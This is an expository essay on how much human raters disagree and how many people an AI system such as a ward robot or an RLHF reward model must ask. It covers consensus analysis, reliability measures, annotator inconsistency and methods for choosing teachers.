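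The result is still good evidence that American norms have a strong shared component. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings, which would be very unlikely if the averages were arbitrary. But an average can be easy to predict even when individuals differ widely.

People also differ about who deserves moral concern, that is, whose treatment matters morally. *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics* (Jaeger and Wilks, 2023) analysed judgements of moral concern for people, animals and other entities by 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It separated the variance due to the target being judged, the person judging, and the interaction between them, meaning differences in how particular people judge particular targets. All three explained substantial amounts of the variance,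 and the interaction explained as much as either the target or the judge.

Knowing that someone is generous in general and that most people rank lobsters low is therefore not enough to predict whether she thinks a lobster deserves moral concern, because she may have a particular view of lobsters. Some of these particular views may be less firm than they look, since any estimate of this interaction between judge and target includes occasion noise unless the judges rated the same target more than once. Nationality seems to matter less. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, the preprint of the study, reports few differences between the four countries, although all four are wealthy and Western.

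### Agreement on order, disagreement on amounts

Political opponents agree about concrete wrongs more than one might expect from their arguments. Almost 4,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States chose the worse act in pairs drawn from 74 short descriptions of bad behaviour. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate from these choices how severe each political group found each act. In this model, the probability that someone picks one act as worse depends on the difference in severity between the two. The rankings correlated strongly even between the far left and the far right.

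When the researchers gave other Americans abstract statements to compare, such as ones about the importance of respecting authority, the correlation between political camps was much lower. Part of the reason may be that people imagine different cases. One person who reads about disrespect for authority may think of a child being rude to a parent, and another of a soldier ignoring an order. People may also endorse whichever principles suit their politics.

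This is encouraging for methods like TAMER and STAR, because their teachers judge particular actions instead of stating principles. But the descriptions were chosen to avoid openly political subjects, and the correlations compare whole groups. Individual differences within each group largely cancel out in a group estimate, so two groups can agree closely even when a member of one often disagrees with a member of the other. Groups that rank actions in the same order of severity may also disagree about which ones are acceptable.

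In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found a similar mixture in judgements of punishment. They gave nearly 900 jury-eligible Texans descriptions of companies whose conduct had injured someone. Each participant rated how outrageous the conduct was, rated how severely to punish it, or set punitive damages in dollars. Participants largely agreed about outrage and severity, but their dollar awards varied enormously. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no agreed reference point, so two equally outraged people can choose very different sums.

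In the rating model's terms, much of that disagreement is a rater effect. Someone who awards ten times as much as everybody else in every case may still rank the cases in the same order. Whether this counts as disagreement depends on what the ratings are for. It makes little difference for an AI that only has to pick the worse of two actions, but it would matter a great deal for one that had to set the damages. Ali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on ratings by Americans and Germans and found that the choice of rating scale also affects what a model learns.

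STAR's two-valued scale has a milder version of this problem. Two nurses may agree that shouting a patient's name is worse than murmuring it, but put the cut-off for "unacceptable" in different places.

### Differences between countries

The best-known data on moral differences between countries come from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions by people from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, visitors tended to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Countries differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young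 men, so they don't represent their countries well.

Few robots will ever face that choice, so evidence on everyday behaviour is more relevant. Gelfand and colleagues (2011) asked people in 33 nations how appropriate ordinary behaviours were in ordinary situations. They distinguished "tight" nations, which have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, from "loose" ones. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 150 everyday norms in 90 societies. They found that societies whose morality emphasises care and liberty more than purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in the situation.

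A tight culture would appear in the rating model partly as a rater effect, since its members would rate many behaviours lower. But general strictness does not fully explain the findings about vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. People from one society may rate some acts lower than people from another society do and rate other acts higher, much as Ana and Ben did in Tetris. On a ward whose staff trained in several countries, some of the disagreement between nurses may therefore be predictable, and a robot with one teacher would learn the habits of the place where that teacher grew up as well as those of the ward.

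### The same person a week later

None of these comparisons measures how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. To estimate that, researchers asked 288 people, most of them British, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save five others, and participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the first answers harder to recall.

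The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.66. The researchers calculated it separately for each dilemma, across the people who answered, so it measures how stable the differences between people were from one week to the next. Roughly two thirds of the variance between people was stable, and about a third was occasion noise. About half of the ratings changed at least a little, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. A robot that recorded only "permissible" or "unacceptable" would have received the opposite answer from the same teacher about one time in seven.

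Most of the instability looks like noise. People may change an answer because they have thought again, which isn't an error, so the researchers asked for a third round of answers a week later. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, we would expect the new answers to last, but those who had changed once were more likely to change again. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for fewer than a fifth of the changes.

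These dilemmas are deliberately hard, setting one strong moral concern against another, but other tests of moral judgement have similar retest correlations. People may also take less care over an online survey than over feedback to a robot in their own workplace. If so, a nurse's feedback would be steadier than these figures suggest.

If ratings of everyday norms were equally noisy, noise would account for about a third of their variance. Removing that third from the ratings that Strimling and colleagues collected would reduce the typical standard deviation from about 2 points to about 1.6. This is only an illustration, because their participants rated each scenario once, so the noise can't be measured from the data. But it suggests that most of the differences between people would remain even if everyone answered with perfect consistency.

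### Inconsistent answers in AI training data

Developers of chatbots rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a chatbot's answers, and the developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would score any answer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters, usually called annotators, seldom judge the same answer twice, so most of these datasets, like a single round of beauty ratings, can't be used to separate real disagreement between people from error.

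Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used two datasets to check how consistently people rate similar items. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by people from many countries, including some repeated conversations. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

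The second figure overstates the inconsistency, because it includes some pairs of requests that differed in harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same meaning, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in their technical wording.

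For PRISM, they examined 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges, and judged from the content what had probably gone wrong.

| Type of response | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot, from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
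| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is still forming | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

Because Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings. They also classified the cases from their own reading of each exchange, without asking the annotators what they had been thinking. The table is more useful as a list of reasons why pressing a button may not express a view. For example, the nurse in charge of teaching a ward's robot will still press a button to rate how it greets the cleaners, even if nobody on the ward has ever thought about how it should greet them.

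Noise of this kind tends to cancel out over many ratings only if it is equally likely to push a rating up or down. In PluriHarms, however, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale itself, because someone who puts nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. It is unclear whether the consistent annotators were closer to the truth, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

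In that study, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures did little or nothing to predict who would be inconsistent. A team therefore could not pick a reliable teacher by personal characteristics, and would have to ask candidates some questions more than once to find one.

Others emphasise that much disagreement is legitimate. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) distinguishes annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misunderstood instruction, from "human label variation", which reflects real ambiguity or different points of view. It cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. More than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and the disagreement was purely error in fewer than a quarter of these.

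This is compatible with the findings on inconsistency. Someone may understand the instructions perfectly and give a defensible answer, then give a different one next week. Such a disagreement is neither an annotation error in Xu and colleagues' sense nor a stable difference in values. If about a third of the variance between people is occasion noise, as in the dilemmas, quite a few legitimate disagreements may also be temporary.

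Two people can each answer consistently and disagree without differing in values, because they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Strimling and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch behind one of GPT-4.5's errors. The model rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because people thought of hymns and scripture and the model treated reading as a private distraction. If two teammates imagined different acts under one description, their disagreement would appear in the rating model as idiosyncratic variance, even though they could resolve it by agreeing on what the question means.

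### When several answers are acceptable

Some apparent disagreement comes from forcing people to choose. Suppose Ana and Ben both find the same two chatbot answers acceptable. If someone asks them which is better, Ana may pick one and Ben the other, and the dataset will record a disagreement. Asking them which answers are acceptable would show that they agree.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question refers to the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also brought in Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A training method that keeps only the most popular answer treats the other as wrong.

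To measure how often a prompt has more than one acceptable answer, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians from different ethnic backgrounds to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and working life. Each prompt had three answers. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, and they could accept as many as they liked. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers won a majority. Chua and colleagues conclude that a label naming only the winner measures which answer was accepted most often, but that the whole set of acceptable answers is what matters.

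The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. Suppose they had accepted answers at random at that rate, without reading them. If p is the chance that one person accepts an answer, the chance that at least two of three people accept it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.65, this comes to about 0.72. Using 0.72 as p in the same formula gives the chance that at least two of the three answers to a prompt win a majority. That chance is about 0.80, almost exactly what Chua and colleagues observed. The figure therefore follows from how readily participants accepted answers, and would have been much the same whether or not they agreed about particular answers.

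The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were not answering at random. On whether to use Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical workplace advice. Two also accepted one that explained the tension between the national language and business habits, and both answers are reasonable. The arithmetic also does not undermine the study's main point about measurement. In 70 per cent of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, which a forced choice could not have recorded.

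This is less of a problem for STAR, because its social channel is for marking what is permissible, while its effectiveness channel is for marking what works best. Teammates who would each choose a different action may still agree about which actions are allowed. If they do, any one of them could teach a robot what is allowed, provided she doesn't press "unacceptable" just because she would have done something else.

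Other disagreements would persist under any format. Chua and colleagues cite a survey in which 49 per cent of young Malaysians supported the existing privileges for Bumiputera, the Malays and other indigenous peoples, and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Answers varied by ethnicity and region, with 73 per cent of young Malays supporting the privileges and 65 per cent of young people from East Malaysia favouring equal treatment. Because the two positions are incompatible, an AI that learned from any one young Malaysian would learn a view that about half of the others reject.

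### Which judgements one person can stand in for

How well one person's rating can represent the group depends on its reliability, the share of the variation that would reappear with a new set of raters. If the ratings have to agree in level as well as in order, the reliability of a single rating is the shared variance divided by the total:

reliability = var(S) / (var(S) + var(R) + var(RS) + var(E))

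The three other terms in the denominator need different remedies. Asking the same nurse again and averaging her answers reduces occasion noise. If she is stricter than her colleagues overall, the robot could compare her answers with theirs on a few cases and adjust for the difference. The rater-by-scenario effect is harder to correct. Repeating the question only gives a clearer measure of her own view, and knowing that she is too strict about noise does not reveal that she is too lenient about privacy. The robot can discover that only by asking her colleagues about privacy too.

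One teammate's feedback is therefore most useful where the rater-by-scenario effect is likely to be small. She can probably compare two familiar actions well, such as waking a sleeping patient to deliver a parcel and leaving it at the desk, if everyone pictures them the same way. She is less reliable about exactly where unacceptable behaviour begins, or how severe a penalty should be in absolute terms, since people who rank actions in the same order can still differ about both. Her views on who deserves moral concern, or on questions that divide people by conviction or background, may be sincere and stable but still a poor guide to her colleagues' views.

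Reliability also depends on which scenarios the researchers include. If the scenarios range from handing a patient a glass of water to pushing a patient aside, nearly all of the nurses will rank them in the same order, the shared variance will be large, and any one nurse will seem to represent the others very well. But a robot seldom needs advice about such clear cases. It is more likely to ask about borderline ones, such as how long to wait for a slow patient to clear the corridor. These all fall in the middle of the scale, where there is less shared variance and where a small difference between two nurses can decide whether the robot may go ahead. A test of whether one nurse can teach the others' norms should therefore use the cases that the robot would ask her about.

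## How many people must be asked, and which ones?

How many nurses a robot should ask depends on why their answers differ. If the ward has one norm and nurses sometimes misreport it, each extra answer helps the robot identify that norm. If the nurses hold two different norms, extra answers mainly show how many nurses hold each one.

### One norm, imperfectly reported

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people in an unfamiliar community about local beliefs, because they don't know the right answers or which informants to trust. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a model that estimates both from the pattern of agreement between informants. It makes three assumptions.

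- Common truth: each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group. "Correct" means correct according to the culture.
- Local independence: people answer independently of one another.
- Homogeneity of items: each person has a fixed competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any of the questions. The questions are therefore equally difficult.

Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses among the L options, so the chance of a correct answer is

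D + (1 − D)/L

Suppose each nurse has a competence of 0.5 and the robot asks yes/no questions. A nurse knows half of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 75 per cent of the time. The majority of three nurses is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has a probability of 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84 per cent. The majority of five is right 90 per cent of the time.

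These figures are averages, and the robot can be much surer of some answers than of others. Each of these nurses is three times as likely to be right as wrong, so each vote in a side's lead triples the odds that it is right. A vote of 4 to 1 gives odds of 27 to 1, or a 96 per cent chance of being right. A vote of 3 to 2 gives odds of only 3 to 1, so the robot learns no more from it than from a single nurse. Five nurses would give the right answer with at least 95 per cent confidence on only 63 per cent of questions.

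Romney and colleagues calculated how many informants a researcher needs to do better than that with yes/no questions.

| Average competence | To settle 95% of questions with 0.95 confidence | To settle 95% of questions with 0.99 confidence | To settle 99% of questions with 0.999 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | Well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

To use this table, the robot needs to know how competent the nurses are, and it has no answer key to mark them against. The model gets round this by comparing nurses with each other. Two people give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise match only by chance, so persons i and j match with probability

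D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

If M is the share of questions on which they actually match, then (LM − 1)/(L − 1) estimates D_i D_j. One pair of nurses gives only the product of their two competences, but three nurses form three pairs, which is enough to work out each competence. Suppose the estimates are 0.72 for the first and second nurses, 0.45 for the first and third, and 0.40 for the second and third. The first nurse's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The other two have competences of 0.8 and 0.5. With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer finds the competences that fit best.

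The model then takes a vote, weighting each person's yes/no answer by ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]. A nurse with a competence of D = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.94, and one with D = 0.5 gets 1.10. The more competent nurse can therefore outvote two of the less competent ones, but not three.

To test the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The students' competences, estimated only from how much their answers agreed, correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the real answers. The weighted vote got 39 of the 40 questions right, and with only two strong students and two weak ones, it still got 37 right.

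A small team should not rely too heavily on the individual scores. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) explains that the model's competence estimates differ, sometimes substantially, even among equally competent people. The model also needs many questions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) says that consensus models cannot be applied to a single question, so a robot could not use one on its first question.

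### Averaging ratings

The formal model takes only categorical answers, such as yes or no. For ratings on a scale, researchers use the Spearman-Brown formula. If one person's rating has reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging k people's ratings leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the rest by k. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of 5 ratings has a reliability of 0.68, the average of 10 has 0.81, and the average of 20 has only 0.90.

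A reliability of 0.3 is close to the lowest agreement at which Romney and colleagues would trust their model. They think its assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between two informants is much lower. For yes/no questions, that correlation is roughly the square of the informants' average competence, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a competence of about 0.55.

An average can be highly reliable even when individuals disagree. A robot that asked ten nurses could estimate the ward's average opinion fairly reliably and still have little information about what any one nurse would accept.

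Researchers who test AI models against human ratings can need far more people than this. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to estimate how many ratings it takes to show that one model predicts human judgements better than another. Even with 1,000 items, a test based on the average size of the models' errors needed at least 25 raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. A strict rater lowers the score of every item she rates, so her errors on different items don't cancel out as independent errors would.

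### Errors that people share

Errors also don't cancel out when people make the same ones. The question the 41 students got wrong as a group was whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. Most answered "true", but his surname was Douglas. Romney and colleagues concede that no researcher can guard completely against such errors.

Suppose that each person's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of k people is

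σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first does not. If ρ is 0.3, ten people provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and even a thousand provide less than 3.4 would. Nurses who trained together or who discuss the robot at lunch may well have correlated errors.

The consensus model is especially vulnerable to shared mistakes because it infers competence from agreement. People who make the same mistake agree with one another, so the model rates them as highly competent and gives their votes more weight. In Riyadh, for instance, most of the men underestimated support for women working, so even the middle guess in a room of 30 would probably have been too low.

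### When the team is divided

Now suppose that nobody misreports anything, but three members of a team of five think an action is acceptable and two think it isn't. A teammate chosen at random will give the minority view 40 per cent of the time. If the robot asks three teammates and goes with the majority, it will still get the minority view 30 per cent of the time, because three of the ten possible groups of three include both members of the minority.

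| Team's split | People asked at random | Chance that most of them hold the minority view | Chance that they disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 to 2 | 3 | 30% | 90% |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 0% | 60% |

Asking three people is therefore much better for revealing that an evenly divided team disagrees than for identifying its majority view. If the robot asks all five, it will know the majority view for certain, but two people will still reject that view, however often it asks.

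In a large organisation, the robot can't ask everyone. If 60 per cent of a big hospital's staff hold one view and 40 per cent the other, most people in a random sample of 25 will hold the minority view about 15 per cent of the time. In a sample of 101, this falls to about 2 per cent. The closer the split, the more people the robot must ask to find the majority view.

The number of people the AI must ask also depends on how finely it can adjust its rules. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves that the sample must grow in proportion to the complexity of the set of policies a decision procedure can choose from. If the set is complex enough, the procedure can find a policy that happens to suit the people it asked and nobody else. A robot that only has to decide whether to read names aloud needs fewer respondents than one that writes a code of conduct from their answers.

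### Finding two norms in one set of answers

Consensus analysis can also help distinguish a divided team from a team of poor reporters. It starts with a table of how often each pair of people agree, corrected for chance. Factor analysis then breaks the table into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement the pattern accounts for.

If everyone is reporting the same norm, one pattern accounts for nearly all the agreement, because any two people agree only to the extent that both know the norm. The first eigenvalue is then several times as large as the second, and everyone has a positive score on the first pattern. If two subgroups have different norms, the second eigenvalue is larger than it would be with a single norm. Scores on the second pattern are positive for one subgroup and negative for the other, which shows who belongs to which.

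Romney and colleagues applied this test to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the second for 8 per cent, so the researchers concluded that people shared a set of beliefs. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative scores on the first pattern. To check whether there were two cultures, the researchers analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately, but found no common pattern even among them. The town therefore had no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although earlier writers had assumed that such beliefs were part of Latin American culture.

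Researchers often require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second. This can miss a real division. Suppose a ward has two equally large subgroups whose norms give the same answer to a share q of the yes/no questions, and everyone is equally competent. Apart from chance variation, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

q / (1 − q)

If the subgroups agree on 80 per cent of the questions, the ratio is 4 and the ward passes the test, even though half of the nurses would object to the robot's conduct on the other 20 per cent. Easy questions inflate this ratio, as they do reliability, so the robot should also check how the nurses divide on each borderline question.

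*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimates that about 20 raters per item are enough to measure how polarised different groups are, and that more raters add little. If a team has subgroups, newer versions of the consensus model, such as the one in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), can estimate more than one set of correct answers.

### When individual answers count as a team's view

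Organisational researchers often describe a team by averaging its members' answers to questions such as how safe it is to admit a mistake. They usually check first that the members agree.

One common measure, r_wg, compares the variance of the answers within one team, s², with the variance they would have if people chose at random:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²_E, where σ²_E = (A² − 1)/12

A is the number of points on the scale, so σ²_E is 2 for a five-point scale. Complete agreement gives an r_wg of 1, and researchers usually accept 0.70 or more.

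The other two measures compare teams with one another. MSB is the mean square between teams, which is large when their averages differ. MSW is the mean square within teams, which is large when teammates disagree. For teams of k members,

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

The intraclass correlation ICC(1) estimates how reliably one member's answer measures the team, and ICC(2) estimates how reliably the team's average does. If wards of five nurses have a between-ward mean square (MSB) of 3 and a within-ward mean square (MSW) of 1, ICC(1) is 0.29 and ICC(2) is 0.67. The Spearman-Brown formula converts between them. Researchers commonly look for an ICC(2) of at least 0.70, but they often accept an ICC(1) between 0.05 and 0.25.

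Critics object that the 0.70 thresholds are only conventions, and each measure has other weaknesses. The r_wg measure compares a team's answers with random answers spread evenly across the scale. In practice many people avoid the low end, so answers vary less and the team appears to agree more. A version of r_wg for questionnaires also rises with the number of items, so ten items with individual scores of 0.5 have a combined score of 0.91.

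A team can also have a good r_wg and still disagree about whether a robot's action is permissible. Suppose five nurses rate an action 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale. The variance is 0.3 and r_wg is 0.85, well above the threshold. But if the robot treats ratings of 4 and above as permissible, the nurses are split 3 to 2. With yes/no answers, r_wg is much stricter, and a team of five passes only if it is unanimous.

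Both ICCs depend on differences between teams. If every ward in a hospital follows the same rules, ICC(1) may be near zero even though the nurses agree almost completely, because the wards hardly differ. ICC(2) also rises with team size. If ICC(1) is 0.1, a team of 25 has an ICC(2) of 0.74. The team's average is then reliable enough to use by the usual standard, but any one member's answer is a very poor guide to that average. A robot with one teacher depends on ICC(1), the measure for which researchers accept the lowest values.

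### One person speaking for a firm

Studies of whether good personnel practices make companies more profitable typically ask only one person per company to describe its practices, according to *Measurement error in research on human resources and firm performance* (Gerhart, Wright and colleagues, 2000). Using data from 14 large organisations, they found that respondents from the same company agreed so little that a single respondent's answers were very unreliable. Their 1998 working paper, *Measurement error in research on human resource decisions*, explains that earlier researchers had missed this because they either ignored differences between respondents or estimated their effect with the wrong methods. Both mistakes made the measures look more reliable than they were.

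Many of these questions were about practices, which are at least partly matters of fact. If senior staff can't agree on how their company hires and pays people, we have little reason to assume that one nurse can report a hospital's unwritten rules. But a large company is harder to observe than a ward, where staff can see how their colleagues behave.

People agree more when they judge something they have both seen. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found, across many studies, that different supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance had an average reliability of 0.52. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of four supervisors would raise this to 0.81. Colleagues' ratings appeared to be less reliable than supervisors'.

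Researchers dispute whether such figures measure error. *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) argues that differences between raters are often systematic and should not count as random error. Two supervisors may disagree because they see an employee in different situations, and both may be right.

### The leader, the loudest and the nearest

The calculations above assume that the robot chooses people at random. In practice, it is likely to hear most from whoever is in charge, whoever complains and whoever is nearby.

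The leader's feedback may not reflect the whole team's norms, even though she is an obvious person to ask because she may have written some of the rules and can enforce them. The study of financial advisers showed that supervisors and the people they supervise can have different norms. Staff may also hide from a supervisor what they tolerate among themselves.

When feedback is voluntary, the most vocal members have too much influence. In the team split 3 to 2, if each of the two who object is three times as likely to press a button as each of the others, the minority will provide two thirds of the feedback. Collecting more feedback this way will only make the robot more certain of the minority view.

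Asking only the people who are available causes a similar bias. A robot that delivers supplies during the day will learn from the day shift, but the night staff may have different views about noise. Drawing names at random from the full staff list would correct this, provided most of those chosen agree to answer.

A person's knowledge also varies by subject. Romney and colleagues stress that the best informants in one area may not be the best in another, and cite a study of the Aguaruna in which women knew more than men about varieties of manioc. On a ward, a cleaner may know better than a doctor where a robot can park without being in the way.

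If researchers know who is friends with whom, they can sometimes choose better representatives than a random sample would provide. Dhamal, Vallam and Narahari (2017), in *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation*, collected preferences and friendship links through a Facebook app and compared several ways of choosing representatives. Using the friendship links helped with personal topics such as lifestyle, but a random poll of reasonable size was good enough for social topics such as government policies.

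### Choosing teachers by accuracy and cost

An AI could also choose its own teachers. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that most RLHF systems treat all feedback as if it came from one person. Three well-known projects did so even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time.

In their framework, an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. If it acts, it earns a reward that it cannot see. If it asks, it pays the cost of a particular teacher, who compares two items for it. The teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

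1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(i) − U(j)]))

U is the value of an item, and β is the teacher's accuracy. A teacher with a β of 0 answers at random, while one with a very high β almost always picks the better item. The agent tracks its beliefs about the values and plans several steps ahead, so it asks only when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify asking.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a less accurate teacher can be more informative to ask, because the frequency of her mistakes reveals how far apart two items are in value. A teacher with a β of 1 picks the better item 73 per cent of the time if the values differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. A near-perfect teacher picks it almost every time either way, so the agent learns which item is better but not by how much.

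Freedman and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated tasks in which an agent recommended academic conferences to a student and could consult three professors of very different accuracy. Agents that could choose which professor to ask learned the values more accurately and earned more than agents assigned a professor at random. The randomly assigned agents typically failed to identify the best conference. In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, and the agent had to find the best vaccine without spending too much on testing. It needed fewer tests than agents that followed a fixed schedule.

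The vaccine example fits the framework well because every test measures the same thing: whether the patient is infected. Freedman and colleagues likewise assume that all teachers share one set of values and differ only in accuracy and cost. Their work does not cover differences in values.

If teachers do have different values, the method can treat dissent as inaccuracy. To estimate β, the agent gives each teacher a pair of items for which it already has the correct ranking, and counts how often she picks the worse item. Suppose most nurses think the robot should wait rather than overtake a patient, and one nurse consistently thinks the opposite. She will do worse on this test than someone answering at random. The more consistent she is, the less accurate she will appear, and an agent that relies on the result will stop asking her. Freedman and colleagues warn of the related danger that biased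 estimates of accuracy could lead a system to neglect certain groups, such as those defined by seniority or cultural background. They recommend checking the estimates and setting rules for how often the system consults each group.

### Choosing among people with different values

Much of the later work also assumes that teachers share the same values. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets a teacher's accuracy vary by topic, which would suit the cleaner and the doctor but not two nurses who want different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, reports that most methods for selecting teachers still model them as differing only in accuracy.

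Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives each person a separate reward model and has a jury of these models vote on what the AI should do, so the choice of jurors matters. In her first version, she selected jurors at random, with equal numbers from each period in which people gave their judgements, and left better methods for later.

Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, choose annotators to cover the full range of judgements, and value minority and majority views equally when they evaluate the result. Their method needs fewer annotations than asking people indiscriminately, but only if the pool of annotators is large and diverse. The gain for neglected groups may also be small. In two experiments, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measured how far the worst-served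 group fell short of its best possible result, on a scale where 1 means no shortfall. Actively choosing comparisons reduced the figure from 1.091 to 1.080 in one experiment and from 1.099 to 1.070 in the other.

*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing both the question and the people to ask. A language model estimates which question would most reduce uncertainty about everyone's views. A second model groups people with similar backgrounds and answers into clusters, picks the person at the centre of each, and predicts how the others would have answered.

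They tested this on large opinion surveys, training the models on answers from Americans in the South and using them to predict the answers of Americans in the West. In an election survey, with only 10 per cent of people answering in each round, the method was 17 per cent more accurate in relative terms than the best alternative after one question and 13 per cent after four. In one comparison, the method correctly predicted 49 per cent of answers to new multiple-choice questions when it asked 10 per cent of people, and 51 per cent when it asked half.

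A prediction that is right about half the time can help describe a population, but it is a poor substitute for asking a colleague what she will accept. A ward also has no survey of thousands of similar wards to show which nurses tend to agree. With a team of five, asking all five about the borderline cases is simpler and more accurate.

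## What does an AI learn when several people's judgements are pooled?

After a robot has asked all five nurses on a ward, it still has to turn their answers into something it can act on. Most training methods pool the answers, which means they combine several raters' judgements into one training signal. Developers can take a majority vote, average the ratings, or train on everyone's data together. With the last option, the training procedure still applies a voting rule, even though nobody has to choose one.

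### One norm from several buttons

Suppose n teammates judge the same action in the same situation. Let y_i be 1 if teammate i signals that the action is permissible and 0 if she signals that it is unacceptable. A learner that minimises squared error looks for the number q that makes this sum as small as possible:

(q − y_1)² + (q − y_2)² + … + (q − y_n)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n) / n

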